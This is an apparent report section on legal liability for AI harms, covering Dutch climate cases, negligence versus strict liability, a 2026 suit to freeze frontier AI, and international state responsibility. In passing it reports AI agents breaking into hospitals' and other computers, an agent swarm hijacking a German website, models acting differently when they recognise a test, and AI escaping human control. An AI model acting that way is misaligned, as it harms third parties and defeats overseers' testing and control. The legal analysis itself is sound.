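Courts can hold companies to duties drawn from international law without a special statute if an existing one is vague enough. The Dutch Civil Code makes it unlawful to violate "unwritten law" on proper social conduct. Two Dutch climate cases show how far a judge can use international law to interpret an open standard like this one, and where that method fails.

The environmental foundation Urgenda and 886 citizens sued the Dutch government for doing too little about climate change. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The court held that Urgenda could not rely directly on the no-harm rule or the UN climate convention, because states owe those duties to one another. But it presumed that the state meant to honour them, so it could consider them when deciding how much care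 the state owed its own people. Dutch lawyers call this interpretive use of a principle a "reflex effect", and it let citizens benefit from rules they could not enforce.

The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019 on a different basis, the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It took the 25% figure from the lower end of a range that UN climate scientists had published for developed countries in 2007 and that the Dutch government had accepted as necessary.

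Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, then used the Civil Code against a company. In May 2021 the court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut the group's net carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. The order covered emissions from customers burning Shell's fuel, though Shell only had to make a serious effort to reduce those. The judges used the Guiding Principles to interpret the duty of care, and thought the principles were so widely endorsed that it made no difference whether Shell had committed itself to them.

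On 12 November 2024 an appeal court cancelled the order, though it agreed that Shell must limit its emissions and that human rights help to define how much care a company owes. The court found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which a single oil and gas company must cut emissions. It found that Shell's existing plans went far enough for the company's own operations. It doubted that an order would reduce emissions from Shell's customers, since Shell could stop reselling fuel and other companies would sell it instead.

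*Big Oil on Trial* (Donovan, 2026) reported in October that Shell was still defending itself before the Dutch Supreme Court. Donovan is a long-standing critic of the company. Milieudefensie has also sued the bank ING over its part in climate change, and a court has allowed that case to proceed, according to Milieudefensie's *De eerste overwinning in onze Klimaatzaak tegen ING!* (2026).

A Dutch judge could probably find that an AI developer owes a similar duty of care, but deciding what to order would be harder. There is no accepted figure for how far a developer must reduce the risk of a catastrophe, so a court that could not set a percentage for Shell would be unlikely to set one for OpenAI. It could more easily order particular precautions, such as monitoring any agent that has internet access during training.

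Like the argument that someone else would sell the fuel, a developer told to stop training powerful models could argue that a competitor would train them instead. That argument might succeed against an order to stop training altogether, but it is no defence to a break-in by the developer's own agent, which is more like pollution from Shell's own refinery than from a customer's car.

### Negligence and strict liability

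Anyone who suffers harm can also rely on ordinary liability law. Suppose an American developer's AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers and a patient dies. The patient's family could sue the developer without proving that any government had been careless, but what they would have to prove depends on which liability rule applies.

| Rule | What the family must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
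| Negligence | The developer owed them a duty of care, broke it and so caused the death | Identifying a reasonable precaution that the developer left out |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Training or running the agent was such an activity and caused the death | Persuading a court to extend the category to AI |
| EU product liability | A defect in the product caused the death | An agent still in training may not be on the market |

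The last rule comes from a 2024 EU directive, which expressly treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive compensates only individuals, so the hospital could not use it to recover the cost of repairing its systems.

Negligence is the usual rule in America. Like a state's duty of due diligence, it does not make a careful developer liable merely because something went wrong. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, wants courts to treat frontier AI development more like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. American law calls an activity *abnormally dangerous* if it is uncommon and creates large risks to others even when done carefully. People who carry out such an activity must pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, published by Tech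 Policy Press, also compares advanced AI to blasting, as well as to nuclear waste.

Weil's main argument is that negligence is the wrong test for AI because a court looks for a specific precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. If nobody knows how to make a very capable system reliably safe, there may be no such precaution, and the developer escapes liability for a risk it chose to create. Under strict liability, the developer would pay anyway, so it would have a reason to invest in safety research or delay a model even when no court could say exactly what it should have done.

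No company or insurer could pay for an AI accident that killed a million people, let alone one that caused human extinction. Gabriel Weil called such harms "practically non-compensable" in a 2024 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* outlines his solution, which combines strict liability with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. He would also use *punitive damages*, sums a court adds to compensation, to cover the uninsurable risk.

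An invented example shows how this could work. An agent causes $1 million of damage, and experts conclude that the same failure had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster instead. The expected cost of that disaster is

$1 trillion × 1/10,000 = $100 million

so the court would award $1 million in compensation and $100 million in punitive damages. The developer would then pay for the disaster in instalments, through near misses, before it happened.

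This is an elegant answer to the problem that nobody could sue after a catastrophe that ended the world, but it has practical weaknesses. Somebody must supply the figure of 1 in 10,000, and experts on AI risk disagree about such numbers by large factors. American courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and this one would be 100 times the compensation.

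Weil accepts that treating software development as abnormally dangerous would significantly extend existing law. The category normally requires a risk of physical harm, so it would fit the patient's death much better than the copied Medicare statistics. Developers could also argue that AI is no longer uncommon because more than a billion people use it. That argument seems weak, because very few companies train frontier models, just as few people blast tunnels even though many use them.

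A more serious reply is that strict liability could discourage useful work. A developer may earn only a small part of the value its model creates for others, such as doctors who use it to find a treatment. If it had to pay for all the harm but received little of the benefit, it might do too little of this work. Ramakrishnan, who compares the two rules in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, considers this problem in cases where third parties misuse a model. He also considers the information that lawsuits produce. A negligence trial examines how the developer behaved, which can expose poor safety practices and damage its reputation, while a court applying strict liability may never need to examine that behavior.

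Other critics argue that negligence law has adapted to new technologies before, and that a special rule for AI would treat victims of the same injury differently depending on what caused it. A family would have to prove carelessness if ordinary faulty software killed their relative, but not if AI did. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay sceptical of the liability movement, compares the movement's supporters with earlier reformers of American accident law. But it concedes that they have a point and that modern AI is plausibly more dangerous than traditional software.

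The case for strict liability is strongest for physical harm caused by a frontier developer's own agents, because the developer controls those agents, holds most of the evidence and profits from the training. The case is weaker when a stranger misuses a model months after its release. Strict liability would also fit the ILC's 2006 principles on compensating foreign victims. Rossini (2026) points out in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that important gaps remain in the liability of companies that develop the models.

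### The lawsuit to stop frontier AI

Liability rules mostly apply after harm has occurred, but on 12 November 2026 four American nonprofit groups asked the San Francisco Superior Court to act beforehand. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want an *injunction* (a court order) barring the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best ones on the day of filing. They also want to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable systems by themselves.

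The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful" and "unfair" business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint names five practices as unlawful:

- making AI systems that improve themselves;
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual tasks;
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
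- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that the companies might lose control of.

The groups also call the companies' conduct a *public nuisance*, meaning an interference with the health or property of a whole community.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the summer's break-ins and an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites a document Anthropic filed for investors that week, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, the uninsurable risk Weil describes.

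The groups must first show that they have a right to sue. Since 2004, private parties have been able to use this law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the groups may be able to meet this requirement.

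They must also show that the practices are unlawful or unfair. Hacking is the easiest of the five because it is already a crime, although the companies will probably say they never intended it. No California law prohibits the development of superintelligence. The companies could argue that SB 53 allows them to train frontier models as long as they publish frameworks and report incidents. But the California Supreme Court held in 1999 that failing to prohibit an activity is different from making it lawful. Judge Simma drew much the same distinction when he criticised the *Lotus* presumption in the Kosovo case.

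The remedy is the biggest difficulty. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, distinguishes proving that AI is risky from proving that a court may suspend a whole category of technology. California judges can decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law where it would require them to decide complex policy questions that belong to the legislature or a regulator. The proposed order would also be hard to apply, because a judge might have to decide whether a new model that is better at medicine but worse at hacking is "more capable". Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were also doubtful about suing to prevent an AI catastrophe.

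A narrower order than the one the plaintiffs want would have a better chance. The court could require the companies to isolate agents during training, because the break-ins are documented and the precaution is familiar. Such an order would be consistent with the Shell appeal, in which the court upheld a general duty of care but rejected a sweeping target.

No court had ruled on the claims by 13 November, and none of the companies had filed a response. Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026) reported no further developments five days later.

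Governments have brought similar cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 28 September it asked a court in Highlands County to stop the company from building new models without independent safeguards. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the request was still pending in mid-November. After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place, though it is unclear how much the lawsuit influenced that decision. Eight other states sued the company in October, seeking financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

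Ordinary law can also discourage companies from slowing down together. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes a separate case alleging that leading AI companies broke competition law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown. Developers could therefore be sued either for continuing or for agreeing to slow down. Legislation requiring a slowdown would largely remove that conflict, because companies would not need a private agreement.

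## Proving a breach and finding a court

Winning a lawsuit against an AI company would not establish that its government broke international law. In the example of the damaged hospital, the host government ignored the developer's warning, so the hospital's state has a reasonable claim against that government. But to get compensation, the hospital's state would have to prove what the government's inaction caused, and it would probably have no court to go to if that government were American or Chinese.

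### Responsibility for doing nothing

The basic rules are in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which is not a treaty, though the ICJ treats many of its articles as customary law. It is separate from the articles on preventing cross-border harm that the Commission finished in the same year. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it under international law breaches one of its obligations. The conduct can be an omission, and damage is not a general requirement.

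Attributing the agent's break-in to the government would be very difficult. The government would need to have instructed, directed or controlled the company, and in the Bosnian genocide case the International Court of Justice required "effective control" over each operation in which the crimes took place. According to the court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the judges did not attribute the Srebrenica massacres to Serbia, even though it had given the Bosnian Serbs substantial financial support and paid some of their officers. A government that only buys a developer's models or subsidises its data centres has a much weaker link to what an agent does.

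A claim for failure to prevent harm avoids this problem because it concerns the conduct of ministers and regulators, which is always the state's own. In its climate opinion, the United Nations court held that when a state has failed to regulate private emitters, the question of attributing the emitters' conduct to the state "does not arise". The claimant must still identify the obligation that the government neglected. *Doing the utmost* (2025), an article on Columbia Law School's climate blog, reads the opinion as rejecting due diligence as a separate duty. The hospital's state would therefore do best to base its claim on the no-harm rule.

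The position is different if a government runs the AI system itself. In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Tsvetelina van Benthem imagines a state's defensive AI system interfering with another state's sovereignty without the system's operators knowing. Attributing the interference to the state would be fairly easy, and the dispute would be about whether the rule on sovereignty requires intent.

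A host government might plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made it materially impossible to comply. This excuse fails if the state helped cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. A government with a month's warning could hardly call the break-in unforeseen, and it was able to telephone the developer.

The timing of the breach is a bigger problem. Under Article 14, a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event only when the event occurs. The ICJ applied the same rule to the duty to prevent genocide. To bring a claim in the month between the warning and the attack, the hospital's state would therefore need to rely on a different duty, such as the duty to assess risks, which Costa Rica breached when it built its road. This matters most for a catastrophe such as human extinction, because nobody would be left to bring a claim afterward.

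### What the inaction caused

A state can be responsible for a breach that caused no harm, but it owes compensation only for harm that the breach caused. In the Bosnian case, for example, Bosnia could establish the breach by proving that Serbia had the means to try to stop the genocide and manifestly did not use them. It did not have to prove that Serbia could definitely have stopped the genocide.

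To decide on compensation, the judges asked whether the genocide would have happened even if Serbia had done everything it could. They could not conclude with enough certainty that such efforts would have prevented it, so they awarded Bosnia no money, only a declaration that Serbia had broken its obligation to prevent the genocide.

Under this reasoning, a state can ignore a duty of prevention and owe little compensation. Nobody can know how well a government's efforts would have worked if it made none, and in the Bosnian case that uncertainty benefited the state that had done nothing. The ICJ was more generous to the victim in 2022, when it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million. The judges required Uganda to prove that its failures had not caused the injuries in Ituri, a district it had occupied. But Uganda had special duties as an occupying power, so a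 court might not extend that approach to a government that hosts AI companies.

The hospital's state has a better case on causation than Bosnia had. Serbia would have had to restrain a separate army, whereas the host government could have ordered a company to switch off an agent. The causal link would be weaker if the government's only failure was not sending an inspector. Suppose the repairs cost €10 million and experts agree that an inspection would have had a 60% chance of preventing the attack. A court could award the full €10 million, nothing, or €6 million for the lost chance. The ICJ has never set a percentage for "sufficient" certainty, and in the Bosnian case it did not award a share of the loss.

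The climate opinion deals with harm that has many contributors. The United Nations court kept its usual test for causation, "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. It rejected some governments' argument that nobody could prove causation for climate damage, and others' argument that the judges should presume it. Applying the test to climate damage involves asking whether climate change caused the event, which scientists can often answer, and how much of the damage is due to a particular state, which depends on the case. The judges considered it scientifically possible to work out each state's total contribution to emissions.

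If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the logs may lead to a single company, which makes the case simpler in one way than a claim over climate change. If the developer, the servers and the user were in three different countries and all three governments had been careless, the hospital's state could claim against any of them, but it could not recover more than its total loss. A court could also reduce the award if the hospital's negligence, such as poor security, had contributed to the damage. The comparison with climate change works less well for catastrophic risk, because no unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide exists to measure how much each country's developers add to the danger.

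### Opaque systems and missing evidence

Developers often cannot explain why an AI model behaved as it did. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, Buchan (2026) distinguishes the causation that a rule may require for a breach from the causation a victim must show to receive reparation. He says lawyers have paid little attention to the first kind in disputes over force because the causal link is usually plain when a state fires a conventional weapon. The issue is harder to avoid with AI systems because they can act in ways that nobody intended.

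Nuno Marques, a researcher at Leeds Law School, argued in March 2026 that a causal link is still required when an AI system is opaque, although the opacity complicates the analysis. A court would ask whether the harm would have happened without the state's conduct, and whether the connection was direct and foreseeable enough to hold the state responsible. He thought an outsider who corrupts a model's training data would not normally break that connection, because the technique is well known and a careful state would anticipate it. Only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented attack might break it.

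Buchan and Marques are mainly concerned with AI that states deploy themselves. Opacity should matter less in a claim about poor supervision, at least if the missing safeguard was containment. An agent with no internet access cannot reach a foreign hospital, so the claimant would not have to explain why the model behaved as it did. A claim that the government should have required better safety tests would be harder to prove, because the claimant would need to show that the tests would have revealed the problem. This is even more difficult because some models behave differently when they appear to recognise a test.

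Access to evidence may be a bigger obstacle than opacity. The developer holds the logs, and the host government holds the record of what its officials knew. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) allowed a victim state to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence when the other state controls the territory where the evidence is. But a court still needs some evidence to infer from. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the ICJ spent 54 paragraphs on questions of proof, 24 of them on outside fact-finding, including reports from two UN investigations. AI incidents have no comparable UN investigators, so a victim might have to rely on the developer's own account.

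### Which states can complain

The hospital's state can complain because it is an *injured state*, meaning that the host state owed it the obligation individually or that the breach specially affected it. It must notify the host state of its claim, and it can lose the claim if its conduct amounts to accepting that the matter has lapsed. If it is claiming on behalf of a private hospital, it may also have to show that the hospital first tried the host state's courts. That rule would not normally apply to a direct attack on a government's own computers, such as the Medicare breach.

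If one failure of supervision injures several states, each can bring its own claim. Van Benthem cites a report that a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in spring 2026 and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Germany could complain about that incident without Australia's agreement, but it would have the same problems proving a breach.

States that have suffered no injury can sometimes bring claims too. In 2019 The Gambia, a West African country, sued Myanmar over the genocide of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Mondaq's *The Gambia v Myanmar* describes Myanmar's objection that the victims were not Gambian and that any right to sue belonged first to neighbouring Bangladesh. The International Court of Justice rejected the objection in *Application of the Genocide Convention* (2022). The American Society of International Law traces the Court's reasoning to a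 1951 opinion, in which it said that the parties to the Genocide Convention have no individual interests under it, only a common interest in preventing genocide.

The Gambia won its case at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) on 19 November 2026, after seven years. *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* (Becker and Trapp, 2026) describes the judgment as the first in which the ICJ held a state directly responsible for committing genocide.

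Lawyers call duties that a state owes to all other states *erga omnes* obligations. In the climate opinion, the United Nations court held that these include the duty to prevent significant cross-border harm from greenhouse gas emissions, because all states have a common interest in shared parts of the environment such as the atmosphere and the high seas. An uninjured state can demand that the responsible state stop the breach, guarantee not to repeat it, and make reparation to the victims, but it cannot claim reparation for itself.

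This would not give every state a right to complain about damage to one hospital, which is mainly a matter between two governments. The argument is much stronger for an AI system that might escape human control, because every state has an interest in human survival. But the Court's reasoning was about a shared natural environment, and no court has yet extended it to a danger from technology.

### The barrier of consent

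A state that has the right to complain about a breach may not have the right to sue over it. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have agreed to its jurisdiction. They can agree for a single case, through a treaty, or by making a general declaration in advance, which lawyers call accepting the Court's *compulsory jurisdiction*. The two leading AI powers have no such declaration in force.

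| State | Compulsory jurisdiction | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Gave notice of withdrawal in 1985, after Nicaragua sued it |
| China | No | The People's Republic has never made a declaration |
| France | No | Withdrew in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand sued it over nuclear tests |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Excludes disputes with current and former Commonwealth members |
| India | Yes | Also excludes Commonwealth disputes |
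| Germany, Japan and Canada | Yes | Each has its own exceptions |

Australia accepts compulsory jurisdiction, but it cannot use this route to sue the United States, which has withdrawn its acceptance. It could not sue Britain this way either, because both countries belong to the Commonwealth. The withdrawals by France and the United States show that a government can leave when it dislikes being sued.

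The Gambia did not need a declaration from Myanmar because the Genocide Convention contains a clause giving the ICJ jurisdiction. No AI treaty has such a clause, so a claimant would have to find an older treaty that covers the harm. The 1971 Montreal Convention on aviation safety, for example, requires states to try to prevent the sabotage of aircraft, and Libya used the convention's jurisdiction clause to sue the United States in 1992. The convention might apply if someone used an AI agent to bring down an airliner, but it would not cover an attack on a hospital.

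Host governments could also agree to arbitration, as Britain did over the *Alabama* and Canada over the Trail smelter. They might agree in order to protect a valuable relationship, but a government with a weak case has a reason to refuse. Even a binding judgment may achieve little against a great power. In 1986 the ICJ ruled for Nicaragua against the United States, which then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

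### Protest, sanctions and countermeasures

A government that has no court to hear its claim can still send a formal protest. This takes very little effort, helps to preserve the claim and gives the host government notice of it.

The hospital's state can also take unfriendly but lawful steps, known as *retorsion*. It could stop buying the developer's products or end voluntary cooperation with the host government. It would not have to prove a breach because it would not be breaking any obligation of its own. Broader trade sanctions need more care, since they may violate a trade treaty.

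*Countermeasures* go further. If the host state has broken the law, the injured state may temporarily stop performing one of its own obligations towards that state, such as a payment due under a cooperation agreement. The International Law Commission set strict conditions:

- The purpose must be to make the other state comply, not to punish it.
- The response must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.
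- The injured state must first demand compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to preserve its rights.
- It may not use force or violate fundamental human rights.
- It must stop once the other state has complied.

The greatest danger is being wrong about the breach, because the countermeasure would then be unlawful. Suppose the hospital's state disabled the servers running the agent. This might qualify as an urgent countermeasure if the host government had broken a duty to stop the attack. But if the servers were in a third country that had done nothing wrong, the host government's breach would not excuse violating that country's rights.

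The law is even less certain for states that were not injured themselves. The ILC left open whether they can take countermeasures on behalf of others, and referred only to "lawful measures". Countermeasures also favour states that already have economic power, because a small country is unlikely to change American or Chinese policy by suspending one agreement.

### An advisory opinion on AI

The UN General Assembly can ask the ICJ a legal question without any particular state's consent, and no state can veto the request. In 1994 it voted 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask about nuclear weapons, despite opposition from most of the nuclear-armed states. Its request about climate change had far more support. Le Moli (2026), in *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability*, reports that 132 states co-sponsored it.

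The timetable below draws on the climate opinion, the United Nations' *Request by the General Assembly for an advisory opinion of the Court* (2023) and Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | Vanuatu and other small island states begin seeking an opinion |
| 1 March 2023 | Draft resolution circulates at the UN |
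| 29 March 2023 | General Assembly adopts the request |
| 20 April 2023 | Court sets deadlines for written arguments, which it later extends |
| 15 August 2024 | Final deadline for written comments |
| 2 to 13 December 2024 | Hearings |
| 23 July 2025 | Court gives its opinion |
| 20 May 2026 | General Assembly welcomes the opinion and calls on states to comply |

The process took just under 28 months from the vote to the opinion, and almost four years from the start of the campaign. The delay was partly because the International Court of Justice heard 96 states and 11 organisations. If the Assembly adopted a question on AI in March 2027 and the Court worked at the same speed, it would answer in July 2029. The Court can be quicker when it treats a request as urgent. It took about ten months to answer a December 2024 question about Israel's obligations towards the UN and aid organisations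 in the occupied Palestinian territory.

No government appears to have formally proposed a question on AI. A government might model one on the climate request, asking what states must do to prevent AI systems developed under their jurisdiction from causing significant harm abroad, and what the legal consequences are if they fail. The answer could settle several disputed points, such as whether the no-harm rule covers damage to data, whether a government must assess risks before a developer trains a dangerous system, and whether states owe duties on catastrophic AI risk to all other states.

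An advisory opinion would not be binding, and it would not decide whether the United States was careless in June 2026. The judges can also refuse a request that is really an attempt to bring a dispute between two governments before them without consent. But the UN General Assembly described the climate opinion as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law", and national courts and legislatures could treat an opinion on AI the same way.

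Asking too early is also risky, because the evidence on AI catastrophe is much less settled than the evidence on climate change was. A broad question might produce another uncertain answer like the one on nuclear weapons, or a ruling that the no-harm rule covers only physical damage, which would leave victims worse off than the present ambiguity does. The Assembly could more safely ask a narrower question, such as whether a government that learns of an AI agent breaking into another state's critical systems must warn that state. The judges could answer that largely from *Corfu Channel*, without predicting what AI will do next.
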